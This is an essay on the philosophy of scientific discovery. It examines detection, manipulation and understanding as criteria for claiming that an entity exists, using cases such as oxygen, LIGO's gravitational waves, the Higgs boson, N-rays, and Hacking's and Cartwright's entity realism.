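# Criteria for discovering an entity: detection, manipulation and understanding

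## What a claim of discovery says

In the philosophy of science, to discover an entity is to find something that exists and that nobody in the relevant community had found before, such as a chemical element, a particle or a continent. Philosophers also speak of discovering a new property of something already familiar. They disagree about what a person must have done to count as having discovered something. Some require only that the person has reliably detected it. Others require that the person has used or measured it, and still others that the person has a roughly correct idea of what it is. The disagreement is sharpest over things that no one can see, such as electrons. It now extends to AI models, because researchers claim to have found abilities in a model, or particular features of its internal activity, that they know only through what happens when they test or alter the model.

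### Ideas and things

Philosophers have mostly used "discovery" to mean the way scientists come by new ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* lists things, events, causes, properties, theories and hypotheses among what people can discover, but most of the literature it surveys is about how new hypotheses arise. In 1840, William Whewell divided the process into a "happy thought" that no rule can produce, the binding together of known facts under the new idea, and the testing of the result. Later writers tended to use "discovery" only for the happy thought, or for the thought and its working out, and to leave out the testing. In the twentieth century this became a distinction between the "context of discovery", in which someone conceives an idea, and the "context of justification", in which someone defends it. Many philosophers left the context of discovery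 to psychologists, because they thought a flash of insight has no logic to assess.

In that vocabulary, a chemist who imagines a molecule has made a discovery of sorts even if no such molecule exists. Schindler (2015), in *Scientific Discovery*, finds this usage somewhat paradoxical because it concerns the invention of theories and hardly touches the finding of phenomena. Discovering things in the world is different because the evidence is part of the discovery, and this kind of discovery has received far less attention. Schindler (2025), in *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery*, calls the neglect "somewhat scandalous", since the discoveries that excite people are the electron, the structure of DNA or the Higgs boson, not the hypotheses that led to them.

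### One verb, several claims

Some of the difficulty comes from the verb "discover", which has several meanings. Jason (1979), in *The Concept of a Discovery*, compares everyday sentences that use it. If John discovered his wife's body, he was the first to observe an object. If he discovered that his wife had been murdered, he was the first to learn that a proposition is true, and he may have worked it out without observing anything. If he discovered how to open his father's safe, he acquired a technique, perhaps without knowing why it works. Grammar doesn't reliably show which meaning is intended. "Early humans discovered fire" has the same grammatical form as the sentence about the body, but it means that they learned how to start and control a fire.

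Someone who discovers a thing normally learns something about it. John sees that he has found a body and that the person is dead. Jason thinks such knowledge is not required. Suppose John has bad eyesight and takes the body for an old rug. It still seems correct to say that he discovered his wife's body. He would never have put it that way himself, but the description comes from whoever reports the discovery.

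The same thing happens in chemistry. Carl Wilhelm Scheele, an eighteenth-century Swedish apothecary, believed that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston. Guided by that theory, he isolated a gas in which candles burned brightly. He named it "fire air", and chemists now call it oxygen. Scheele discovered oxygen in the sense that he isolated the substance, but not in the sense that he had the modern concept of oxygen as an element. Jason argues that historians know well enough what Scheele did, but that the sentence "Scheele discovered oxygen" is unclear.

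### A success word

"Discover" is a success word, meaning that a thing must exist for anyone to discover it, however carefully they search. Peter Achinstein, one of the few philosophers to have offered a definition of discovery, starts from this condition. Schindler reports that, on Achinstein's account, nobody can discover pixies or unicorns. Robert Hudson, who offers a rival definition, also requires that what the discoverer describes and demonstrates really is the object in question.

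Anyone who claims to have discovered an entity is committed to its existence, which later work may disprove. If that happens, scientists say that there never was a discovery. Eighteenth-century chemists, for example, had reasons for believing in phlogiston, but none of them discovered it, because it does not exist.

Theodore Arabatzis disagrees. He has argued that one can analyse scientific discovery without any commitment about whether the discovered thing is real. Schindler says in *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* that he is sceptical of this view. It might appeal to historians because it lets them trace how physicists came to accept electrons without deciding whether electrons exist. But chemists once accepted phlogiston too. If "discovery" meant only acceptance, the word would cover both phlogiston and oxygen, and would no longer distinguish between them as most people want it to.

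### Existence, entitlement and credit

"Thomson discovered the electron" combines three questions: whether electrons exist, whether J. J. Thomson's evidence in 1897 entitled him to say that they do, and whether he deserves the credit. These correspond closely to the three components Schindler finds in Achinstein's account, which concern what exists, what the discoverer knows, and priority.

Whether an entity exists and whether someone is entitled to announce it are separate questions. A fortune-teller who announces an unknown planet may be right that it exists, but she was not entitled to say so. An experimenter whose instrument has a fault that every reasonable check has missed may be entitled to announce a particle that does not exist. Entitlement also builds up over time, and a community may want more evidence than an individual had. *Are There Really Electrons?*, an article in *Physics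 Today*, puts "discovered" in quotation marks in its introduction when referring to Thomson, and adds that the evidence that convinced all but the most stubborn sceptics accumulated later.

Credit for a discovery is even less closely tied to whether the entity exists. In 1932 Carl Anderson observed the positron, the positively charged counterpart of the electron, without much help from theory. At about the same time, Patrick Blackett and Giuseppe Occhialini obtained evidence for it with the help of Paul Dirac's equation, which had predicted antimatter. All three men had evidence of the particle, but Anderson published first, and he received a Nobel Prize in 1936. Schindler defends the relevance of publication because other scientists can check only what they can read. But the order of publication could easily have been reversed, as he grants, and it has no bearing on whether positrons exist.

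No more than three people can share a Nobel Prize, and Schindler suspects that this is why none of the hundreds of experimenters who found the Higgs boson shared the 2013 physics prize with the theorists Peter Higgs and François Englert. Jason regards credit as an honour that a community gives, usually without stating what the discoverer had to understand to earn it. So who received the honour is weak evidence of who met which standard. The criteria of discovery mainly concern what someone must have done, or must know, to be entitled to claim that a thing exists.

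### What there is to discover

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* counts a thing as observable if people can, under favourable conditions, perceive it with their unaided senses. This includes planets and platypuses but not proteins and protons. An unobservable entity, in this sense, is one that nobody can perceive unaided and that people know through its effects. Scientists use "observable" more broadly, for anything their instruments can detect.

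A natural kind is a class of things that belong together because of their own nature. Gold is a natural kind, but weeds are not, because a plant counts as a weed when a gardener does not want it. On one common view, every natural kind has essential properties, which are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for membership. Schindler would include negative charge and spin among the electron's essential properties, while allowing that physicists may never know whether they have identified them all.

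Philosophers disagree about how far the division of things into kinds is independent of people. Stathis Psillos ties scientific realism to a structure of natural kinds that does not depend on anyone's mind. Anjan Chakravartty argues that properties are independent of minds, but that people often group them into kinds by convention. If Chakravartty is right, someone who announces a new kind is partly reporting a discovery and partly deciding how to classify what was found.

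A property is a way that a thing is, such as its mass or its charge. A disposition is a property that shows only under certain conditions. Dry sugar is soluble, for example, even though it doesn't dissolve until someone adds water. Abilities are also dispositions, since a sleeping pianist still has the ability to play the piano. Dispositions are difficult to discover because a thing may have one for years without showing it. Failing to observe a disposition is evidence that it is absent only if the conditions were right for it to show.

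### Realism and its main rival

Scientific realists hold that unobservable entities can be discovered. In their view, the world scientists investigate exists independently of minds, claims about it are literally true or false, and our best theories give us knowledge of it, including the parts we cannot observe. Most realists add that even the best theories may contain mistakes and are at most approximately true.

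Bas van Fraassen's alternative is constructive empiricism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains as the view that science aims at truth only about the observable aspects of the world. Accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate, roughly that what it says about observable things is true. A constructive empiricist can therefore work with electron theory and leave open whether electrons exist. On this view, someone who says "Thomson discovered the electron" claims more than science requires anyone to believe.

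The best-known argument for realism, made by Hilary Putnam, is that the strikingly accurate predictions of scientific theories would be a miracle if realism were false. Van Fraassen replies, by analogy with evolution, that the success of surviving theories is no surprise because scientists drop the ones that fail. That explains why the survivors do well as a group, but it leaves open why a particular theory works, and the answer may lie in its account of unobservable things. A separate objection, about base rates, is that even if false theories rarely succeed, most successful theories could still be false if true theories are rare enough to begin with. Nobody has an independent way of knowing how rare they are.

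General arguments of this sort may be the wrong way to decide whether a particular entity exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Achinstein's study of Jean Perrin, who argued in 1908 for the reality of molecules. Achinstein concludes that a compelling case for any given entity has to come from the evidence about that entity, even if one grants the realist some friendly assumptions. This seems right, at least for anyone judging a particular claim, because even a realist about science in general still needs to know whether a signal came from a new particle or an equipment fault.

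### Discovery-that and discovery-what

Evidence can show that something exists without showing what it is. The distinction goes back to the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn. According to Schindler's *Kuhn on Scientific Discovery*, Kuhn held that a discovery requires both discovery-that, which is finding that something new exists by observing it or its effects, and discovery-what, which is arriving at a sufficiently correct conception of it. These can come in either order, since theorists sometimes describe a thing long before anyone observes it.

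Schindler illustrates the pair with the discovery of America. Christopher Columbus reached land that Europeans of his day did not know about. He believed until his death that he had found a new sea route to the Far East, and he took Cuba for Japan. In Schindler's account, Amerigo Vespucci was the first to realise that the land was a new continent. When the cartographer Martin Waldseemüller put it on a map in 1507, he named it after Vespucci, whom he called its discoverer. So Columbus made the discovery-that and Vespucci the discovery-what, and if a full discovery requires both, neither man discovered America alone. The continent was new only to Europeans, since people already lived there, and both Achinstein and Hudson define discovery relative to some group.

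Schindler writes that Columbus discovered that there was a new continent. Taken literally, this cannot be quite right, because Columbus never believed it. He learned that there was land where he had landed. We describe that land as part of an unknown continent, just as we call Scheele's fire air "oxygen". Discovery-that must allow for a discoverer who describes the find wrongly. It is harder to say how wrong the description can be before we should stop calling the find a discovery, and the American case cannot settle this. Schindler built his account for natural kinds, which America is not, and he leaves open how far it extends beyond them.

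### Four candidate criteria

Philosophers and scientists have used four kinds of achievement to judge whether someone was entitled to claim a discovery. Detection requires a signal that the entity produced and that the claimant can distinguish from the effects of other possible causes. Ian Hacking championed manipulation as a criterion in the case of electrons. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence for a New Entity* quotes, it requires that experimenters can rely on the entity's causal properties to interfere with something else. Measurement requires a value for one of the entity's properties, such as its charge, and reason to believe that the value belongs to the entity and not to the apparatus. Understanding requires a sufficiently correct conception of what the entity is, which Columbus did not have of the land he found.

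## Detecting something: signal, background and artefact

A signal counts as a detection if it gives scientists sufficient reason to accept that the entity exists. According to *On the “Direct Detection” of Gravitational Waves* (Elder, 2024), how much reason is sufficient depends on their background knowledge and the standards of their field. They don't have to encounter the entity itself. For example, a hiker in New Zealand who finds olive-green feathers, droppings and a shredded tent may have detected a kea, a mischievous parrot, without seeing one.

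Most detections are of things already known to exist, so they are not discoveries. The makers of a carbon monoxide alarm, for example, can test it with a bottle of the gas. Someone who claims to have detected a new entity usually has no sample to test with, so they have to argue that the instrument would respond to the entity if it were there, and that nothing familiar would produce the same response.

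### From the source to the record

In September 2015 the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) recorded a gravitational wave, a travelling distortion of space, for the first time. The wave came from two merging black holes and reached both LIGO sites, at Hanford in Washington State and Livingston in Louisiana. Each site has two arms, 4 km long and at right angles, and a passing wave changes the length of one relative to the other. The change is ΔL = hL, where L is the arm length and h is the strain, which measures the wave's strength at the detector. Elder puts ΔL at about 10⁻¹⁸ metres, which makes h roughly 2.5 × 10⁻²².

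Laser light travels along both arms, and a sensor measures how far the two beams are out of phase. Computers convert this measurement into a value for the strain more than 16,000 times a second. To calibrate the conversion, the physicists push the mirrors with lasers and record how the instrument responds, since nobody can produce a suitable gravitational wave on demand. They compare the noisy strain data with about 250,000 calculated waveforms and look for a match at both sites.

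Each stage of such a chain affects the final record. Pessoa (2019), in *A Causal-Pluralist Metatheory of Observation*, divides the chain into a source, a medium, an obstruction and a receptor, and argues that an observer can treat any of them as the thing observed. When the Moon turns red in an eclipse, for example, the colour carries information about the Earth's atmosphere, which has filtered the sunlight. An artefact is a result that comes from the instrument, the analysis or the test rather than from the thing studied. Pessoa treats instrument artefacts as observations of the instrument, and the mistake is to attribute them to something earlier in the chain.

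Instruments can also miss things that are there. Heinrich Hertz saw no deflection of cathode rays by an electric field because, as J. J. Thomson later found, the gas left in the tube conducted electricity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) describes a similar problem in the search for weak neutral currents, interactions in which a neutrino strikes a particle and remains a neutrino. One group had designed its apparatus to record only events that produced a muon, a heavier relative of the electron. Neutral currents don't produce muons, so the apparatus could not record them until the group changed the setting. As with dispositions, a failure to detect something is evidence against it only if the instrument would have responded had it been there.

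### Estimating the background

The background is whatever the instrument would record if the entity were absent. LIGO's physicists could not switch off gravitational waves to measure it, so they shifted the Livingston record by a tenth of a second relative to the Hanford record, searched the mismatched pair for coincidences, and repeated the search with further shifts. A gravitational wave takes at most about a hundredth of a second to pass from one site to the other, so they could treat any match in the shifted records as an accident. Sixteen days of data gave them the equivalent of 608,000 years of background. From this they estimated that noise would produce a match as strong as the 2015 signal about once in 203,000 years, a chance of roughly 2 in 10 million during the sixteen days.

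The method assumes that noise at the two sites is independent. If a disturbance shook both at once, shifting the clocks would remove that coincidence along with the genuine ones, and the background estimate would be too low. Partly for this reason, it matters that LIGO also records thousands of auxiliary channels that monitor sources of noise.

In the search for neutral currents, the main worry was that stray neutrons could imitate the events, so physicists had to show that neutrons could not account for all of them. Members of the Gargamelle detector group found different evidence persuasive. Some relied on a single photograph of a neutrino scattering off an electron, and others on the distribution of candidate events through the detector, which differed from that of the neutron background. David Cline, who worked on a neutral-current experiment, eventually remarked, "At present I don't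 see how to make these effects go away." This is roughly the logic of detection, although "at present" is an important qualification.

### Direct and indirect detection

LIGO and its Italian partner Virgo called their result the first "direct" detection of gravitational waves to distinguish it from earlier work on a pulsar, a star that sends out regular radio pulses. Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor had found this pulsar orbiting another star. Taylor and Joel Weisberg used the arrival times of its pulses to work out that the orbit was shrinking at the rate expected if the pair was losing energy as gravitational waves. LIGO and Virgo accepted in their paper that this work had demonstrated the existence of the waves, so by their own account the earlier, "indirect" detection was enough for a discovery.

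In *The Concept of Observation in Science and Philosophy* (1982), Dudley Shapere defines direct observation as follows: someone directly observes x if an appropriate receptor receives information that has travelled from x without interference. The receptor doesn't have to be an eye. Current physical theories of the source, the transmission and the receptor determine what counts as information and as an appropriate receptor.

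Shapere's main example is the centre of the Sun. Reactions there release neutrinos, which interact with matter so rarely that the Sun absorbs or scatters hardly any of them. Physicists who catch a few of them are therefore directly observing the Sun's centre. Light from the centre scatters countless times on its way out, so anyone who uses sunlight to study the centre has to infer what it is like. Catching neutrinos also takes plenty of calculation, but Shapere counts reasoning as inference, in the sense that matters, only when there is a specific reason to doubt it.

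*Shapere on Observation* objects that Shapere's definition is absolute while his examples are probabilistic. A neutrino, for instance, will only very probably escape absorption and scattering. Ahmed (2025), in *The epistemological status of the direct and indirect observation distinction*, raises the more serious problem that an undisturbed signal need not justify any confidence. Light from the mountains of the Moon reached Galileo's telescope without interference, and he had tested the telescope on objects on Earth. His contemporaries still disputed that the mountains existed, because they did not share his assumption that the Moon resembles the Earth.

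Physicists also disagreed about whether to call LIGO's detection "direct". *Relativistic Lighthouses* (2014), written before that detection, reports an argument that the pulsar evidence is no more indirect than any other. In both cases, physicists use electromagnetic signals to follow the motion of masses, stars in one case and mirrors in the other, and infer a gravitational wave from that motion. Taylor made much the same point about LIGO's electronics and long calculations. After a poll, the collaboration kept "direct" out of the paper's title but allowed it in the text.

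Elder thinks the word "direct" does mark a real difference. Confidence in LIGO's result rests mainly on models of an apparatus that its builders can adjust and test, while the pulsar result also needs a model of two distant stars that nobody can adjust. Ahmed replies that this does not make direct methods more reliable in general, since a well-confirmed theory of a distant system may deserve more trust than a poor theory of a nearby one. Touching something is a more direct way to judge its temperature than reading a thermometer, but the thermometer is more accurate. Elder does not claim that direct detection is always better, so they disagree less than it seems. Whether a detection is direct depends on which models it relies on, not on how well those models have been tested.

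### Reasons to trust a result

The philosopher of physics Allan Franklin has collected strategies that experimenters use to tell a genuine result from an artefact. The simplest is calibration, in which they check that the apparatus reproduces something already known. For instance, they can test a new spectrometer by checking whether it shows the Balmer series, a familiar set of lines in the spectrum of hydrogen. They can also look for a known artefact. Chemists who measured the infrared spectra of organic molecules sometimes had to mix the sample into an oil paste, and seeing the oil's expected spectrum was a sign that the instrument was working.

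Ruling out alternative explanations is harder because someone has to think of them first. Scientists who claimed to have observed electric discharges in Saturn's rings argued that faulty telemetry, lightning, dust and the environment around the planet could not have produced the signals. Voyager 1 and Voyager 2 recorded the same result, which made a fault in either spacecraft a less likely explanation.

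Detecting something with independent instruments is strong evidence that it is not an artefact, because different instruments tend to go wrong in different ways. Biologists see the same pattern of dense bodies in cells with light microscopes and electron microscopes, which rely on different physics. If the pattern were an artefact, it would be a remarkable coincidence for both to produce it. But two instruments that share a flaw can agree and both be wrong, so how the confirmations differ matters more than how many there are.

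Sometimes the result itself is too orderly to be a fault. Galileo's telescope might have produced spurious spots of light near Jupiter, but hardly spots that eclipsed one another and moved like a small planetary system. Agreement with a well-supported theory can help as well. When two experiments found the W boson, a particle that carries the weak nuclear force, they measured its mass as about 81 and 80 GeV, and theory had predicted about 82. (A GeV, or gigaelectronvolt, is a unit that physicists use for the masses of particles; a proton has a mass of about 1 GeV.)

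However, agreement with theory can also persuade people to stop looking for mistakes. Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas stopped looking for errors in their measurement of the electron's magnetism when the value matched their theoretical model. Later measurements converged on a different value. Franklin does not claim that any one of his strategies, or any fixed combination of them, guarantees a correct result.

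### Five sigma and the look-elsewhere effect

Particle physicists often detect a new particle as a bump in a graph. They count collisions, plot the counts against the combined mass of the particles that came out, and look for an excess above a smooth background. Chance alone makes the counts vary. If the background is expected to give 10,000 events in some range of masses, the standard deviation, written σ (sigma), is about the square root of that number, or 100. A count of 10,300 would be a three-sigma excess.

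The p-value is the probability that the background alone would produce an excess at least as large as the one observed. For three sigma it is 0.135%, or about 1 in 740. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 0.27%, which is twice as large because it also includes equally large shortfalls. At five sigma, the current standard for claiming a new particle, the p-value is about 2.9 in 10 million.

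This standard seems excessive until one considers how many places physicists search. Suppose they examine 100 independent ranges of mass and there is no new particle in any of them. The chance of at least one three-sigma excess is

1 − (1 − 0.00135)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.126

or about 12.6%. This is the look-elsewhere effect. Physicists call the significance at the chosen spot "local" and the significance after allowing for the whole search "global". In the example, three sigma locally is worth little more than one sigma globally. A five-sigma excess would survive the same correction at about four sigma, since the chance of finding one anywhere in the 100 ranges is only about 3 in 100,000.

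The places where a chance bump could appear do not all have to be in one experiment. In the 1960s many particle physicists treated a three-sigma bump as an informal sign of a new particle. They raised the threshold to four sigma after someone pointed out that, with so many graphs plotted each year, chance would probably produce a three-sigma bump in one of them.

The p-value is the probability of getting data at least this extreme if there is no new particle. People often misread it as the probability that there is no new particle, which can be very different. Suppose experimenters search 1,000 places, and only one contains a real particle. Even if they are certain to detect it, they should also expect about 1.35 false three-sigma excesses. More than half of the excesses they find would then be false, even though each has a p-value of about one in a thousand.

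A strict threshold also cannot correct a mistaken background. Suppose the true background in the earlier example is 10,300 events, 3% higher than the physicists think. A typical count will then look like a three-sigma excess even though no particle is present. If they collect a hundred times as much data, the same 3% error will look like thirty sigma. Only Franklin's other strategies guard against this kind of error, because the five-sigma rule deals only with chance fluctuations.

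### The Higgs boson

The Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, predicted the Higgs boson but not its mass, so physicists had to search a wide range. Two large groups, ATLAS and CMS, did so at the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. A Higgs boson decays almost at once, and the detectors record only what it leaves behind. In one kind of decay it leaves two photons, and physicists can calculate the mass of whatever produced them from

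m² = 2E₁E₂(1 − cos θ)

where E₁ and E₂ are the photons' energies, θ is the angle between them, and the units make the speed of light equal to 1. Two photons of 62.5 GeV flying apart in opposite directions, for example, give a mass of 125 GeV. Ordinary collisions also produce pairs of photons, with many different masses, whereas pairs from a Higgs boson pile up near a single value.

On 4 July 2012 ATLAS announced an excess of 5.0 sigma and CMS one of 4.9 sigma, both at a mass of about 125 or 126 GeV. In the papers they submitted at the end of that month, the figures rose to 5.9 sigma for ATLAS and 5.0 for CMS. These were local significances, and ATLAS estimated that allowing for a search from 110 to 600 GeV would reduce its 5.9 sigma to about 5.1. The two groups used detectors of different designs and saw the excess in more than one kind of decay, which made a shared fault or a chance fluctuation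 hard to believe.

Franklin classes the observation of the Higgs boson as indirect, because the physicists needed statistics to separate it from the background. Elder points out that LIGO needed statistics too, yet Franklin calls LIGO's observation direct. Particle physicists tend to use "observation" to show how confident they are. Elder cites the top quark, where "evidence for" was a weaker claim than "observation of".

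There was little doubt by then that ATLAS and CMS had detected something new. The teams were more careful about what it was, and physicists called it "Higgs-like". Its decay into two photons showed that it was a boson and that its spin, or built-in angular momentum, was not one. Spin zero, which the Higgs boson has, and spin two were both still possible. As Schindler notes in *Scientific Discovery*, the particle was also compatible with supersymmetric theories, which are rivals of the Standard Model.

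The physicists studied the angles at which the decay products flew apart, which depend on the particle's spin and parity. Parity describes how a particle's state behaves under mirror reflection. By March 2013 the results favoured zero spin and positive parity, as the Standard Model required. Schindler concludes that the Standard Model's Higgs boson was not discovered until then.

In March 2013 CERN said that the particle detected in July 2012 was "a Higgs boson", but left open whether it was the one in the Standard Model or the lightest of several. The two possibilities could not be distinguished by the particle's zero spin and positive parity, because supersymmetric theories also allow a Higgs boson with those properties. The detection did not depend on which Higgs boson it was.

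### N-rays and the bump at 750 GeV

In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist in the French city of Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation and named it N-rays after the city. Wilhelm Röntgen had discovered X-rays only eight years earlier, so another kind of ray seemed plausible. Blondlot detected the rays by eye, sitting in a darkened room and judging whether a small spark or a faintly glowing screen became slightly brighter when the rays fell on it. Many French scientists reported the same effect, but physicists in other countries tried and failed to see it.

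The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904. Blondlot was using an aluminium prism to spread the rays into a spectrum, and he read off the positions at which the screen brightened. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark. Blondlot's readings stayed the same, though without the prism there should have been no spectrum.

Wood's test was a blind control, in which someone changes the supposed cause without telling the observer. It showed that the readings came from the observer's expectations. The French confirmations had not exposed this because they were open to the same error. Those observers were also judging tiny changes in brightness at the limit of what an eye can see, and they knew what they were supposed to find.

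The second failure, which involved no such mistake, began in December 2015, when ATLAS and CMS both reported slightly more pairs of photons than expected at a mass of about 750 GeV, where the Standard Model has no particle. Correcting for the look-elsewhere effect reduced the significance from 3.6 sigma locally to about 2.0 for ATLAS, and from 2.6 to about 1.2 for CMS. Neither group claimed a discovery, but theorists wrote hundreds of papers about what the particle might be.

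Interest in the 750 GeV excess was understandable because two separate detectors, ATLAS and CMS, showed an excess at nearly the same mass. Once ATLAS had found a bump there, one in the CMS data was more striking than a bump at an arbitrary mass. But independent instruments protect against faults in a single instrument, not against two modest fluctuations that happen to fall close together. In August 2016 the groups presented about four times as much new data, and the excess had gone. The look-elsewhere correction had already shown how weak the evidence was, and the new data showed that the bump was a fluctuation. This time the mass was fixed beforehand, so only a chance excess at that mass could have been mistaken for confirmation.

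### What detection alone supports

A successful detection supports the claim that something fitting a fairly minimal description exists. In July 2012 the description was roughly "a new boson with a mass of about 125 GeV that can decay into two photons". That claim by ATLAS and CMS would have been justified even if the particle had later turned out not to be the Higgs. If the data show only an unexplained excess, the claim has to be even weaker, because a known particle behaving in an unfamiliar way might be responsible.

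Even a thin description of a new entity requires some theory, mainly about other things. In the 1930s, physicists studying cosmic rays saw some particles that produced showers of other particles and some that passed through matter without producing showers. At first they thought they understood the penetrating particles and were puzzled by the showers. Then Robert Oppenheimer and Franklin Carlson calculated that electrons passing through matter should produce showers. The showers became background, and the penetrating particles, which later proved to be muons, now needed explaining. Physicists had already been recording muons, but they could not claim to have detected a new particle until they knew how electrons would behave.

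## Manipulating something: Hacking's argument and the replies to it

In the 1930s, physicists studying muons had to wait for cosmic rays to produce them, but they could make beams of electrons and aim them at targets. The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking argued that this kind of control is the best evidence that an unobservable entity exists, better than the entity's usefulness in explanations. His position is a form of entity realism, the view that we may believe in entities we can use or causally track without believing the full theories about them. The American philosopher Nancy Cartwright defended a similar view at about the same time, with a different argument.

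### The niobium ball and PEGGY II

Hacking dated his realism from a conversation with a friend about an experiment to find free quarks, meaning quarks on their own. Quarks are the particles inside protons and neutrons, and each has a charge one third or two thirds the size of the electron's. The experimenters cooled a niobium ball weighing less than a ten-thousandth of a gram until it became a superconductor, so that it would not lose its charge, and suspended it in a magnetic field. Then they gradually changed its charge.

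In Hacking's account, quoted in the blog post *Entity realism*, the test for a loose quark is whether the ball's charge passes through zero as it changes from negative to positive. An electron has a charge of −e and a positron +e, so adding them can change the ball's charge only in steps of e. Without a loose quark, the charge goes from −e to 0 to +e. With a quark of charge +e/3 on the ball, it goes from −2e/3 to +e/3 and never reaches zero.

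Hacking asked how they altered the charge on the ball. His friend said that they sprayed it with positrons to increase the charge or with electrons to decrease it. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real". Sankey (2012) points out in *Reference, Success and Entity Realism* that this conclusion is about electrons and positrons, not quarks. Nobody has confirmed a free quark. The existence of electrons was not in doubt, and without them the experimenters could not have interpreted the ball's behaviour, whether or not they found a free quark.

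Hacking's other case is PEGGY II, an electron gun that physicists built at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center in the late 1970s. It produced polarised electrons, whose spins mostly point along their direction of travel or mostly against it. The physicists scattered them off deuterons, the nuclei of heavy hydrogen, to see whether weak neutral currents respect mirror symmetry. If the currents did, reversing the polarisation would not change how many electrons scattered. Reversing it changed the number by roughly one part in ten thousand.

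The gun worked by shining polarised laser light on a crystal of gallium arsenide, which then gave off polarised electrons. According to Sidzińska, in *A Pragmatist Interpretation and Defense of Entity Realism*, someone came across this effect by chance during an unrelated experiment. Nobody had deduced it from theory. Hacking added that PEGGY II would keep working even if physicists had to radically revise their theory of electrons.

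In both cases the experimenters used electrons as tools to study something else. In 1897, by contrast, J. J. Thomson experimented on cathode rays to find out what they were, and so was studying the electron itself. Hacking claims that an entity stops being hypothetical when experimenters can use it systematically to interfere with other parts of nature.

### The argument, premise by premise

Hacking presented the argument in 1982, in *Experimentation and scientific realism*, and again in 1983, in his book *Representing and Intervening*. He describes laboratory work in vivid detail but never sets out his premises. They seem to be roughly these:

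1. Experimenters regularly build devices that use electrons to produce effects in something they understand less well.
2. They design these devices by relying on a few low-level facts about what electrons do, which Hacking calls "home truths", and the devices work often enough.
3. A device cannot use the causal properties of something that does not exist.
4. Therefore electrons exist.

Hacking's argument doesn't require a complete theory of electrons to be true. He thought that physicists use incompatible models of the electron for different purposes and that none of these models is literally true. In 1981, Larry Laudan compiled a long list of theories that made successful predictions but turned out to be false. Hacking can answer Laudan by agreeing with him about theories while still believing in electrons.

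The first premise is the problem, because saying that experimenters "use electrons" already assumes that electrons exist. A sceptic would say only that physicists shone a laser at a crystal, adjusted some magnets and got certain readings from a detector. A defender of the argument needs a reason to move from this description to the one that mentions electrons.

In *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?*, Miller offers five readings of the argument, each giving a different reason for entity realism. The most familiar is a version of Putnam's argument from miracles. On this reading, physicists' success in using electrons is far more impressive than the successes on Laudan's list, and it would be a miracle if electrons did not exist. Hacking said that this was not his argument. He wrote that physicists are convinced that electrons are real before they start building an instrument, so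 they do not infer it from seeing that the instrument works.

On another reading of Hacking's argument, experimenters cannot help treating electrons as real when they use them, so consistency requires them to believe in electrons. Miller thinks this version needs doubtful additions. One is a reason why the rest of us should defer to experimenters, when we might equally defer to the clergy about religious entities. Another is a reason to think that what people are rationally obliged to believe is true.

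Alternatively, Hacking may have meant that experiments like PEGGY II would be impossible without electrons. To prove that, he would have to describe the experiment only in terms of observable things and show that this description implies that electrons exist. Miller finds at most a sketch of such a proof. Margaret Morrison, a philosopher of physics, has described physicists who used quarks to study charm, a property of some quarks, while they were still unsure whether quarks existed. Hacking's defenders might deny that this was manipulation, but if Morrison is right, experimenters can use an entity before they are sure it exists.

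Miller's fourth reading goes back to Giambattista Vico, an Italian philosopher who held that we know what we make. If so, physicists who can reliably produce effects with electrons know that electrons exist. But people often know how to produce an effect without understanding its causes, as bakers did with yeast. Finally, Hacking may not have been offering an argument. He may have thought that anyone who watches the laboratory at work sees that electrons are real, much as Samuel Johnson thought that kicking a stone showed that matter exists. This is less convincing for electrons than for stones, because a visitor to PEGGY II would have seen only a machine.

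Sankey thinks Hacking's argument is an inference to the best explanation, though Hacking denies it. On Sankey's reading, the instruments work, and the best explanation is that they emit electrons. It is hard to see how the order of events could stop the argument from being an inference of this kind.

A sailor who never doubted his compass can still cite a hundred safe crossings as a reason to trust it. Miller also considers this reading viable, though he does not claim it is the only correct one.

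If Sankey is right, Hacking's argument does not avoid the older debate about realism, and van Fraassen can resist it in the same way he resists other arguments of its kind. That matters less to a physicist who wants to know whether a particular entity exists. Physicists already infer causes from effects when they attribute a signal to a source, and a working device that was designed around specific properties of the electron is unusually good evidence of this sort.

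### Cartwright and the most probable cause

Cartwright accepts that she is making an inference, but only of a limited kind. In *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983) she distinguishes inferring the most probable cause of something from inferring the best theoretical explanation of it. In one of her examples, her lemon tree was sick and she suspected that water had collected at the bottom of its barrel. She drilled a hole, and foul water ran out. Anyone who accepts that the water made the tree sick must also accept that the water existed.

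Cartwright thinks theoretical explanations differ from causal ones. Physicists often treat the same phenomenon with several competing theories and choose whichever suits the problem, but they allow only one account of what caused it. According to Ruyant's *Extracting Ontological Commitments from Experimental Practice*, Cartwright holds that abstract theories serve to organise knowledge, which they can do well without being true. Researchers can often identify the cause through controlled experiments and statistics without settling which theory is right.

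Egg (2013), who defends a similar "causal realism", warns against treating a cause as a necessary condition of its effect. Lemon leaves can also turn yellow from lack of iron, so yellow leaves alone do not prove there is water in the barrel. Cartwright's inference therefore depends on how well other causes have been ruled out.

The causal inference can also fail after careful work. The philosopher Mauricio Suárez discusses Joseph Priestley, the English chemist who explained his experiments on gases by the movement of phlogiston. Suárez thinks that Priestley's successful manipulations gave him good reason to believe in phlogiston, and that later chemists overturned that belief with stronger evidence of the same kind for oxygen. On this account, only another causal inference can defeat the first one, not a more elegant theory.

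### What counts as an intervention

An experimenter who wants to show that one thing causes another has to change the first without disturbing anything else that matters. James Woodward made this precise in *Making Things Happen*. Let X be what the experimenter means to change, Y the effect they observe, and I the action they take. I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

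1. I causes the change in X.
2. I takes control of X, so that X no longer depends on whatever normally determines it.
3. I affects Y only through X.
4. I is not correlated with any other cause of Y that acts by a route bypassing X.

For Woodward, X is a cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, at least in some circumstances.

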